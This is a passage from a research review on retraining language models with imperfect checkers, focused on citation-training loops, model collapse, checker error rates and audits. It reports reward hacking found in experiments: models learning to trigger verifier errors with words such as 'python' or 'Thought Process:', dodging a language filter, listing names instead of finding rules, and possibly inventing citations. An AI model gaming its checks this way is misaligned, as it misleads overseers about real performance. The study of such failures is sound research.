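In a 50-round version, a second measure showed the reversal that the theory predicts. The generator's likelihood-based loss on real test images improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The FID kept improving during the later rounds because the checker rewarded images that looked sharp, so a developer who tracked only the FID would have missed the decline.

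The third experiment is the closest to citation training because it used a language model. Yi and colleagues had SmolLM2-135M summarize news articles, and in each of 15 rounds they retrained it on the best 12.5% of its summaries. The test score rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while a model retrained without filtering made no clear progress. But they chose the best summaries by comparing them with human-written reference summaries, so the filter was an oracle with access to the right answers. The experiment suggests that filtered retraining can work for text, but it doesn't test what happens when the checker is biased.

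### Selection and the loss of variety

Ferbach and colleagues model a gate that chooses among several outputs instead of accepting or rejecting each one. A user sees $K$ outputs and is more likely to pick those with a higher reward $r(x)$, and the next model learns from the picks. They prove that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average stops rising only when every output has the highest possible reward, so the variance is zero. The final model produces only the first model's top-reward outputs, in their original proportions.

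Under this model, the amount of variety a citation loop would lose depends on the reward. If the reward were only the checker's yes or no, all accepted answers would score the same, and selection alone would not narrow them further. START's reward has many levels because it also depends on how many claims an answer covers. A loop that kept optimising such a score would end with only the top-scoring answers.

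Selection can also reduce variety that the reward doesn't measure. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator for ten rounds on small photos of ten kinds of object, favouring images that a classifier labelled confidently, whatever the label. The proportions of the ten kinds became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A citation checker that accepts close paraphrase more readily than synthesis could similarly make synthesis rarer in the model's answers, even though its score is meant to measure only support.

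Mixing in real photos prevented this. When one third of the images were generated and the rest were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that a loop stays close to its reference data if the selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training set. With four answers per question ($K = 4$), the limit is 25%. START trains only on selected answers after its warm-up, so it has no such guarantee. The limit may be stricter than necessary, since the photo experiment was stable with a larger share of generated images.

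### How accurate the checker has to be

The selections may also reflect something other than the true reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends the theory to a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform, so that the competitor's next model learns from them. Honest users' choices push the true reward up. The effect of the paid choices depends on the covariance between the true reward and the reward that guides those choices. The loop still moves towards the true optimum if the covariance is positive, but the true reward can fall or oscillate if it is negative. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

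The mathematics doesn't depend on motives, so a checker's mistakes could have the same effect as the dishonest choices. The covariance between true support and the checker's acceptance can also change during training. In the earlier example of a growing blind spot, it is positive at first but negative by the end of round 2.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a threshold for a single round of filtering. Their mathematical model is a classifier that learns to give one of two labels from generated examples, a fraction $p$ of which have the wrong label. The checker accepts correct examples at rate $\phi$ and wrong ones at rate $\psi$. With unlimited data, the new classifier becomes perfect if

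$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if $p$ is above this value. The condition is equivalent to requiring that most of the accepted examples are correct.

TRUE accepted about 45% of the supported ExpertQA statements in AttributionBench and 36% of the unsupported ones, which would put the threshold at 56%. For the LFQA statements, it accepted 64% and 2%, which would put the threshold at 97%. These thresholds are far too optimistic for citations. A classifier with two labels can learn the right rule from a bare majority of correct examples, but a language model trained on answers in which 40% of the citations are unsupported would probably write many unsupported citations itself.

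In an experiment on news summaries, Feng and colleagues found that a more capable model can be a worse checker. Llama-2 wrote the summaries, and either Llama-2 or the stronger Llama-3 selected which ones to train on. Training on Llama-2's selection produced a better model than the original, while Llama-3's selection worked about as well as choosing at random. The acceptance rates, measured on the generated summaries before training, had predicted this order. A developer of a citation loop could likewise measure the checker's error rates on the generator's own answers instead of relying on a benchmark.

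Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, ask how little outside help a loop needs. In their procedure, the model writes several answers to each question, and a quality check keeps a correct one if there is one. The remaining questions go to an outside source, such as a human annotator, which has to answer only a fraction $\beta$ of them correctly. All these outside answers, right and wrong, join the training data. Amin and colleagues prove that the model's error rate falls below any chosen level $\varepsilon$, given enough rounds. With a suitable weight on the outside answers, the required number is about

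$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon) + 2}{\beta} + 1$$

If the outside source is right only a tenth of the time, 58 rounds are enough for an error rate of 5%.

This result assumes a quality check that never makes a mistake, which is realistic for arithmetic and some programming tasks. If a citation checker replaced it, the same proof would show only that nearly all answers eventually pass the checker. The procedure also sends a question to outside annotators only when every answer fails the check. An answer with an error the checker can't detect would pass, so the annotators would never see it.

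### How far the results apply to citations

In the linear model, the checker's centre is the value that the gate pushes neither up nor down. The closest equivalent for citations is the kind of statement that the checker accepts most readily. For TRUE, this might be a short sentence that restates a single passage, since TRUE often rejects sentences that need synthesis or background knowledge. In a START-like loop, the model's answers would then shift towards such sentences, whether or not they answer the question best. To test this, people would have to audit each round.

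The theory only partly carries over to a citation loop. In the linear model, the checker is the only source of new information after the first estimate, but a citation loop can also retrieve real passages in every round, and this new material can help. Feng and colleagues partly attribute Llama-2's improvement to news articles that were not in its original training data. START gets less of this benefit because it trains on documents that the model wrote itself. Even real passages can't correct the checker's mistakes, because they come without labels showing which sentences they support.

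A citation checker's accept region is also unlikely to be a ball. TRUE may accept a close paraphrase, reject a sound synthesis, and accept another sentence with a small unsupported detail. Such a region could have several centres or none, and it may be open at one end, like the accept range that lets the estimate drift forever. If a checker gives higher scores to text closer to the passage, the gate does not stop the model from moving all the way to copying it.

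The theory also assumes that the truth lies inside the ball, whereas TRUE rejects many supported statements. In the linear model, strictness affects only how fast retraining converges. For citations, it could also change what retraining converges to, because a stricter checker may let different kinds of sentence through.

Finally, a single parameter can't describe how well passages support a model's statements. Each statement either follows from its passages or doesn't, and a model can improve on dates while it gets worse at quoting survey results. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a single "true model" may not exist for natural language. For these reasons, their theory can't predict the round in which a citation loop would stop improving, though it is a good reason to expect early gains followed by a plateau or decline.

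### Losing variety and losing support

Researchers use the term "model collapse" for several things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list four: error that grows without limit, output that narrows to a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of flaws from earlier generated data. A growing blind spot most resembles the amplification of flaws, while the disappearance of synthesis is a case of narrowing.

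Variety and citation support can decline independently when a model is retrained on its own cited answers. A model that copies one sentence from each passage produces answers with nearly perfect support but very little variety. If a model instead writes varied answers but keeps adding unsupported details like "over three months", a measure of diversity would not detect the problem.

The remedies differ too. Keeping the data from earlier rounds helps prevent the chance loss of rare types, but it also keeps every false accept from those rounds. Reference data can help with both problems, depending on what it contains. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, the developer can use either real data or the first model's own output as the reference, and the loop stays near the one chosen. Anchoring START to its warm-up data would therefore hold it close to the untrained model's writing. To protect support,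 the reference answers need citations that people have checked. To protect variety, they should include the kinds of sentences that the checker tends to reject, such as those that combine several passages.

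## Checker errors as a training filter and as a reward

As a filter, a checker decides which finished answers enter a fixed training set. As a reward, it scores new answers throughout training, so the model can adapt to the checker's errors within a single run. An error that is harmless in a filter can be damaging in a reward. The best-controlled evidence comes from experiments in programming, arithmetic and logic, where an exact test can show which answers are right, and those experiments did not involve citations.

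### Errors in a filter

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* tested both kinds of checker error on introductory programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote up to 48 programs per problem, and the experimenters built several training sets from them. One set contained only correct programs. To imitate false accepts, the experimenters replaced a quarter of the correct programs in another set with wrong ones. To imitate false rejects, they removed up to three quarters of the correct programs for each problem from the pool and filled the set from the remaining correct ones.

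Every set had 944 programs, with the same number for each problem. A lenient checker normally accepts more answers than a strict one, and a strict checker may accept none for the hardest problems. Without matched sets, the comparison would mix the effect of checker errors with the effects of the amount of data and the difficulty of the problems.

Hiding three quarters of the correct programs changed the success rate on new problems by −0.03 percentage points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63). Admitting a quarter of false accepts lowered it by 1.58 points (interval 0.95 to 2.23). False rejects probably did less harm because they withhold one of several interchangeable programs, whereas a false accept adds a wrong one. Every problem also kept its full number of programs. Synthesis citations have no such substitutes, so rejecting them could do much more harm.

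A second experiment varied the precision of the admitted data, again with the number of programs fixed. The table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged over 23 training runs. The last row shows what the gain would be if it were proportional to precision.

| Precision of the admitted data | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | 7.39 | 6.32 | 5.37 | 3.59 | 1.89 |
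| Proportional gain | 7.39 | 6.47 | 5.54 | 3.69 | 1.85 |

The two rows are almost the same. The model improved even when three quarters of the programs in its training set were wrong. The wrong programs took the place of correct ones, but they seem to have done little other harm.

This is probably too optimistic for a blind spot. The wrong programs presumably failed in many different ways, so the model had no single mistake to learn.

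Training on programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised the success rate by 2.11 points, compared with 5.15 for fully correct programs. Training on programs that had valid syntax but failed at least one test, with no minimum number passed, made almost no difference (−0.10). A partly supported sentence might similarly teach a citation model something useful along with the unsupported detail.

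Sampling more answers did not make up for a lenient gate. When the gate required programs to pass every test, sampling 32 programs per problem instead of 8 increased the gain by 1.62 points. When the gate admitted partly correct programs, the increase was 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Three rounds with a strict gate

The same study ran a full loop on a harder task, writing complete video games from one-paragraph descriptions. The gate accepted a project if the game engine started it without errors. The experimenters first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects. In each round, the model wrote eight projects per description, and the experimenters added the accepted ones to the reference projects and retrained the original model on the combined set.

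The result was tested on 25 tasks from game types absent from the training data. The share of projects that started cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then to 30.9% and finally to 42.2%. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results.

The gain disappeared with a lenient gate that only checked whether the engine could open the project. This gate accepted 887 of the first model's 888 projects, but only 73 of those met the strict standard. After one round of training on the same number of projects as before, the model's clean-start rate was 8.6%, no better than at the beginning.

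The strict gate is exact, but it tests only whether a game starts. According to a judge that played no part in training, the number of projects that started and matched their description rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100. If the two measurements are comparable, the share of projects that matched their description, among those that started, fell from about 57% to 34%. The model improved on both measures, but faster on the one the gate tested. In a citation loop, the checker's score could likewise rise faster than true support.

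### The same errors as a reward

The experimenters then repeated the programming comparison with the checker as a reward, using *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and the checker gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

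Suppose all four answers in a group are correct. An accurate checker gives them the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the checker wrongly rejects one, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The three accepted answers get an advantage of 0.58 and the rejected one gets −1.73, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer. A false accept can't occur in this group, because no answer is wrong. As a model improves, it produces more groups like this one, so false rejects can do this harm more often.

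The experiment compared a checker that wrongly rejected 25% of correct programs with one that wrongly accepted 25% of incorrect programs. With an accurate checker, 48.8% of groups gave no training signal. False accepts reduced this share to 36.7%, and false rejects reduced it to 14.1%. False rejects therefore produced the most training signal, but much of it was wrong. The model trained with false rejects wrote programs with a true score of 0.608 during training, compared with 0.696 for the model trained with the accurate checker.

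The reversal is clear in the training signal, but it may not hold for the model's final ability. On new problems, the model trained with false rejects scored 1.90 points lower than the one trained with false accepts, but the interval for this difference runs from −5.08 to +0.96, so the order could be the other way round.

TRUE rejected about a quarter of the fully supported statements in the ExpertQA setting most like a citation loop. If false rejects have the same effect in citation training as they did here, TRUE would be a worse online reward than its use in START suggests.

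### Errors that a model learns to trigger

In the GRPO experiment, the errors followed no pattern that the model could learn. Egashira and colleagues studied errors with a learnable pattern by adding them to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the right answer to a sum is always known, they could track true accuracy separately from the faulty checker's reward. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Without the added errors, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

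| Checker's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually to a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, to a similar final level |
| Rejects all answers in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
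| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

Models can learn to avoid a systematic false reject. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused errors in the language detector.

False accepts also stop the learning, but they do it by rewarding wrong answers. When the checker accepted numbers close to the right one, its false-accept rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then got the full reward, so the model gained nothing by becoming more exact.

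The two trigger words had different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. "Certainly" is an opening word, and the model could add it and still do the sum. "Python" led the model to write code and invent its output, as described earlier. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

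Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage each answer would get from a perfect checker. $C(t)$ is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same question.

They then repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how often the model used the phrase before training.

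| | Common before training | Rare before training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive conditional advantage | Accuracy stops improving too early | The phrase spreads, and accuracy stops improving too early |
| Negative conditional advantage | Accuracy collapses | The phrase fades, with little effect |

The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would go. One checker accepted wrong numbers both above and below the right answer. Another accepted them on one side only, so its initial false-accept rate was lower. Training with the second checker still went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because its one-sided errors pushed the model towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

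Using a perfect checker in every tenth step prevented most of the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using one in every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct answers, so the phrase's presence does not prove that accuracy has suffered.

A way of answering can trigger a checker's error, just as an odd word can. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and must find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". One checker tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train shown. A model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule. A second checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a list of names failed while a real rule still worked.

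Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with each checker. The model trained with the simple checker increasingly passed the simple test while failing the renamed one. With the stricter checker, the gap between the model's results on the two tests stayed near zero. The simple checker was right about the directions it tested but tested too little, as a citation checker would if it confirmed the names and dates in a sentence but not the relation between them.

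### Three kinds of checker error

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checker errors, mostly in mathematics and programming, and concluded that the errors' effect depends more on their structure than on their rate. They distinguish between random errors, errors that a model can learn to trigger, and systematic errors that are tied to particular inputs but that the model can't trigger.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one of the reviewed studies, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with accurate rewards. This tolerance depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

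Errors that a model can trigger are more dangerous. Some language-model judges accept an answer that contains only a phrase introducing the reasoning to come. When researchers trained a model with such a judge, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:".

Some checker errors are tied to particular inputs. Weak tests for certain programming problems, for example, pass wrong programs regardless of what the model does on other problems. In one study, such tests raised the training reward by more than eight points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. Wrong reference answers in mathematics did more harm. When researchers used the model's own mistakes as the wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the reference answers wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

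A checker's error rates can also change as the model improves. In the earlier case, a checker's detection of wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger. That measurement was made outside reinforcement learning, but Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that a similar fall may occur during training with checkers that compare answers with a reference.

One reviewed study tracked a checker's errors during training, using medical answers that a language model judged against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one. Judging these answers is closer to citation checking than checking arithmetic is, because the judge has to decide whether free text meets a requirement.

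### How the distinction might apply to citations

These experiments did not test citations, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Topical overlap depends partly on the input, because the search engine returns passages about the question whatever the model does. The model can increase the overlap by reusing a passage's terms, but well-supported sentences also reuse them, so the conditional advantage is probably positive. By analogy with the arithmetic experiments, training would probably reach a plateau where the checker's score is high and gives little further guidance on support.

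In paraphrase laundering, the model's own wording triggers the checker's error. Researchers found something similar in a reviewed mathematics study, where they trained a model to satisfy a checker that scored each step of its reasoning. When they rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. A developer could rephrase a citation model's sentences in the same way and see how far the checker's score falls. A drop would not by itself show laundering, because a checker that wrongly rejects ordinary paraphrase would also give sound sentences a lower score.

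For partial support, the trigger would be a common, easily added kind of detail, such as a duration or the word "most". Some of these details are supported, so the conditional advantage could be positive or negative. If sentences with durations are fully supported less often than other sentences, they fall into the cell of the table where accuracy collapsed. The damage would probably be milder than with "python", because the rest of the sentence could still be supported. But each such sentence would move a loop that aims for full support further from that aim. Human judgements of sentences with and without durations would show which case applies.

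### Preference pairs

DPO lies between a filter and a reward. As with a filter, the model trains on a fixed set of answers in each round. The checker scores new wordings only between rounds, so triggers should spread more slowly than with an online reward. But DPO also trains the model away from rejected answers, as an online reward does, so false rejects should do more harm than with a filter.

DPO helps more in some experiments than in others. START gained much less in citation F1 without preference training. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, added DPO to a training loop on school mathematics problems and found almost no benefit; final accuracy was 91.2% with it and 91.0% without it.

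Zhang's pairs suited the purpose because both solutions had the right final answer, but only the better one had sound working. Over 4,426 pairs, the share that the model ranked correctly rose from 46% to 63%. However, the training loss ended at 0.684, close to the 0.693 that the DPO formula gives for a model that hasn't moved from its reference copy. The model had apparently changed very little, so this result doesn't show that DPO is safe when the checker makes mistakes.

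### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Zhang's main experiment compared gates over five rounds, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One gate kept a random solution to each problem, right or wrong. Another kept every solution with the right final answer. The strictest gate also recalculated the arithmetic in each solution, looked for numbers that contradicted earlier steps, and applied simple rules (for example, a count of people can't be negative).

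| Accuracy on new problems | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Final answer only | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Answer and reasoning | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

The answer-only gate looked slightly better than the reasoning gate after round 1, but it was more than five points behind by round 5. In the first round, the reasoning gate had rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers, and Zhang argues that training on such lucky guesses teaches faulty reasoning. Zhang is the paper's only author and its tables have no confidence intervals, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

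The strict gate had an obvious loophole because its arithmetic check could read only simple expressions and automatically passed any solution that contained none. Among solutions with correct answers, the share without readable arithmetic fell from about 22% in round 1 to 12% in round 5, whereas it would have risen if the loop had exploited the loophole. So even an easy loophole is not always exploited more as training continues. Perhaps the solutions with readable arithmetic were better training examples.

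The citation equivalent of a lucky guess is a true sentence whose cited passage doesn't support it. START's gate checks each statement, so it is closer to Zhang's strict gate than to the answer-only one. But TRUE can be wrong about whether a passage supports a sentence, whereas recalculating a sum gives an exact result. Zhang's experiment is evidence for finer checks only if those checks are accurate.

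### How much a loop adds to what the model can already do

Even with a perfect checker, retraining a model on its own answers may only make its existing abilities more reliable. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested this on short programs that transform text. Qwen3-4B trained for two further rounds on its own programs, using only those that an exact checker found to work on examples hidden from the model. Strozzi calls an improvement *amplification* if the model gets better at tasks it could already solve with enough attempts, and *compounding* if the gains accelerate or the model goes beyond those tasks.

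The table shows the share of tasks for which at least one of the model's programs worked.

| | Easy tasks, 8 attempts | Easy tasks, 64 attempts | Hard tasks, 8 attempts | Hard tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The retrained model did better than the earlier model with 8 attempts, but worse with 64. Retraining had made the model's usual solutions more likely and some of its rare ones less likely. When Strozzi repeated the training, the earlier model again did better with 64 attempts in all four runs. The gains also shrank. On easy tasks, the average improvement with 8 attempts fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second.

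*The Verifier is the Curriculum* calls its gains compounding, meaning that improvements build on earlier rounds. After retraining, its game-writing model could solve all 25 test tasks within 32 attempts, up from 84% of them. For the four tasks that the first model had never solved, the study estimates that it would need 25 to 35 times as many attempts as the retrained model. These results are compatible with what Strozzi calls amplification.

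Strozzi's result comes from one small model and one narrow task. If citation loops work the same way, a blind spot would most likely grow out of a habit the model already has, such as adding durations, rather than a new one. Rare good habits would also be at risk, even with an accurate checker. For example, a model that occasionally combines three passages might do so less often after several rounds.

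Strozzi's programs also show what a weaker checker would accept. With 64 attempts at the easy tasks, the earlier model found a program that fitted the visible examples for 79% of tasks, but one that worked on the hidden examples for only 68%. For the 11% of tasks in between, the model found no correct program, and a checker limited to the visible examples would have accepted a wrong one. The same problem could arise when the retrieved passages don't answer the question and the checker accepts something close.

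### Invented references and weak citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* studies citations directly, though not citation training. It examines whether post-training, the training after the initial stage, makes models invent references because an answer with references looks well supported. That would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. The study's hypotheses and analysis were preregistered, meaning they were fixed before any model answered a question.

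Twelve models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine under four instructions. The models came from three families, each with a base model and three later stages of post-training. They had no documents to cite, so they had to produce references from memory.

Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one invented reference from 34% to 74% among the post-trained models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the increase. In the three base models, the request for citations lowered the share from 9% to under 1%, partly because base models often give no citations. A fourth base model, added later, invented more references when asked for them, like the post-trained models.

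Other results fit the reward-hacking explanation less well. The study predicted that post-training would increase invention most on questions whose real sources are obscure, but it found no such pattern. Most of the increase also appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, before any training on preferences or rewards. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, even when they couldn't do so honestly. The study answers the question in its title with "possibly, but not proven".

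It also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as how many there were, without checking whether the citations existed. The post-trained model's answer scored higher in 86% of pairs, mainly because it had more citations. A training reward built this way would give as much credit for invented references as for real ones. It is unknown whether the rewards used to train these models did so.

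A reader or program can detect an invented reference by looking it up. In START, every passage is supplied, so a lookup would confirm all the citations, including the weak ones. Supplying passages therefore prevents invented references, but detecting weak citations still depends on the checker's judgement.

The study put no citations in its category for real works that don't support the claim. Its procedure largely accepted a citation once a database had confirmed that the work existed, so the empty category isn't evidence that the works supported the claims.

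Huang and colleagues suggest looking for signals of support inside the language model. In a related test, a simple classifier used the internal activations of one 8-billion-parameter model as it processed its own citations. On new questions, the classifier ranked an invented citation above a real one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. A classifier for weak support would presumably need its own training examples, with human labels for support.

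In Aly and colleagues' loop, filtering with TRUE seemed to inflate TRUE's own score, which hints that a model trained to cite could exploit an entailment reward. The gap between TRUE's score and actual support could grow faster if TRUE were used as an online reward instead of a filter. In the Thai legal experiment, answers became less complete, which suggests that a model may also exploit a citation reward by leaving things out.

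## Why the loop's own scores can miss a decline, and what human audits add

Training data selected by a checker will get a perfect score from that same checker. In START, every statement in an accepted answer has already passed TRUE, so running TRUE on those answers again would find nothing wrong. The pass rate on new answers is more informative, but in the worked example of repeated filtering, it kept rising while true support fell. To notice such a decline, a developer needs an independent check. The most direct is to have people read a sample of the citations.

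### An error score that stayed at 3%

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* measured how far a checker's score can be from the truth. It used mathematics problems with known answers, but the checker was given only the problem and the proposed solution. The experimenters used the known answers to count errors, never to select or train anything.

The system was a *cascade*, which saves money by giving most of the work to a cheap model. A small model, the student, answers each question. If the checker accepts the answer, it goes to the user. If not, a stronger model, the teacher, writes a replacement. The loop then trains the student on these replacements, so it should need fewer in the next round. START instead trains on the answers that the checker accepts.

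The student was Qwen2.5-7B and the checker was GPT-4o-mini. According to the checker, about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong, and this figure hardly changed from round to round. The true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A copy of the student that received no training stayed near 13%.

The checker's figure could not change much, because the delivered answers were those it had just accepted, plus the teacher's replacements. The checker always gave the same verdict on the same answer, so only the replacements could count as errors.

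The experiment has two important limits. It was a single training run, so another might turn out differently, though chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 3% and at least 14%. The training also made the student worse, whereas START's citations improved. The experimenters tried two student sizes and three teachers, and the student never improved. With continued training, its error rate rose towards 100% as it lost the ability to write answers in the right format. They blame the training data, which contained only the hardest problems, in a style unfamiliar to the student.

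The study concludes that no score computed through the checker would reveal the decline. This conclusion may be too strong, because a checker should reject most answers from a model that has broken down, which would raise the rejection rate. A citation loop would give less warning if its answers stayed fluent and only their support got worse.

### Better students and stricter checkers

The study also measured blind-spot rates without training. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker on school mathematics problems, the rate was 0.12 for a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 14 billion. The three largest students, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, had rates that were similar within the uncertainty, so the increase seems to level off.

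The study's explanation is that a better student's errors are subtler. The same could happen in a citation loop that works well, although fewer of the model's citations would be wrong.

Stronger checkers missed far fewer wrong answers. On harder competition problems, with the student fixed at 7 billion parameters, the blind-spot rate fell from 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.05 with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. If it caught 95% of the wrong answers, it must also have rejected about 15% of the correct ones. The 15% figure is approximate because the test had only 200 problems.

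Rejecting a correct answer in a citation loop removes a good training example, whereas in a cascade it costs money because the teacher has to write another answer.

### The conjectured error floor

Suppose a student is wrong with probability $q_0$ before training, and the checker accepts a fraction $\beta_0$ of the wrong answers. A cascade that trains only on rejected answers gets no direct correction for the errors that the checker accepts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* therefore conjectures that the error rate among delivered answers will stop falling at about

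$$\varepsilon_\infty \approx q_0\beta_0$$

With 40% wrong answers and a blind-spot rate of 31%, for example, the floor would be about 12.5% of all answers. The true floor may be lower, because learning to avoid detectable errors can also help with the undetected ones. If $\gamma$ is the fraction of the improvement that carries over in this way, the formula becomes

$$\varepsilon_\infty = q_0\beta_0 - \gamma\, q_0(1-\beta_0)$$

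The experimenters couldn't test this on real language models because none of their loops improved the student. Instead, they ran a simulation in which a simple classifier sorted inputs into ten categories. The checker accepted every answer in a fixed region covering 70% of the inputs, and elsewhere it compared the student's answer with a strong classifier's. The table gives the true error rate of the delivered answers after eight rounds, averaged over 20 repetitions.

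| Training data | Delivered error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Corrected rejected answers and accepted answers | 0.30 |
| Corrected rejected answers only | 0.25 |
| All answers, with a perfect checker | 0 |

The conjectured floor was 0.438 × 0.764, or 0.33, and both loops with the faulty checker ended below it. For the loop that used only corrected answers, this implies that about 83% of the improvement carried over to errors the checker didn't detect. The checker's own estimate of the error in that loop was just under 5%.

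The simulation's design almost guarantees some kind of floor, as the study acknowledges, because the loop never corrects errors that the checker can't detect. The finding that adding accepted answers to the training data made the result worse is more informative. START trains on accepted answers without teacher corrections, so the floor isn't a safe upper limit there. In the worked example of repeated filtering, unsupported citations that the checker accepts rise from 12.5% to 20.7% of all citations after three rounds.

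The simulation also keeps the blind region fixed, although a citation checker's errors depend on how the model words its sentences, and training changes that wording.

### False acceptance without retraining

A checker's errors can persist even if nobody retrains the model. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers. Each model answered a question, judged its answer in a fresh context, and received the verdict and explanation before trying again. The study followed 6,000 questions and answers through five turns of this loop, across six models and five datasets.

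Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Of the questions the models first got wrong, 87.7% had at least one wrong answer accepted. That share cannot fall from turn to turn, because a question stays counted after one false accept, so even random mistakes would accumulate.

The final answers are better evidence that errors persist. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the questions first answered wrongly ended with a wrong answer that the checker accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended with a correct one.

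Jin and colleagues then replaced the checker with a more selective procedure and left the rest of the loop unchanged. Among questions the model initially answered wrong, the share with a false accept fell to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost exactly the starting value, so the new procedure prevented the loss but added almost no correct answers. The original checker's mistakes therefore seem to have caused most of the loss.

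In another test, each model judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. Loops that use the model's own probabilities to select training data, such as SelfCite and GenDiE, might have a similar problem. However, medical images are very different from citations, and Jin and colleagues caution that a smaller version of their test is not evidence that every feedback loop gets worse.

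### Why a one-time calibration expires

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, correcting its score seems possible. Rogan and Gladen proposed the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by first writing down where the accepted answers come from. For citations, let $\theta$ be the share of statements that have full support, $a_s$ the rate at which the checker accepts them, and $a_u$ the rate at which it accepts the others. The pass rate is

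$$p = a_s\theta + a_u(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - a_u}{a_s - a_u}$$

To estimate the two acceptance rates, people label a sample of statements, called the *calibration set*. In the worked example, the checker accepts 80% of supported citations and 31.25% of unsupported ones at the start, and 60.5% of all citations pass. The formula then gives the correct answer:

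$$\theta = \frac{0.605 - 0.3125}{0.80 - 0.3125} = 0.60$$

The next table continues to use these starting rates in later rounds.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60.5% | 78.9% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Corrected estimate of support | 60% | 98% | 105% | 107% |
| True support | 60.0% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 78.1% |

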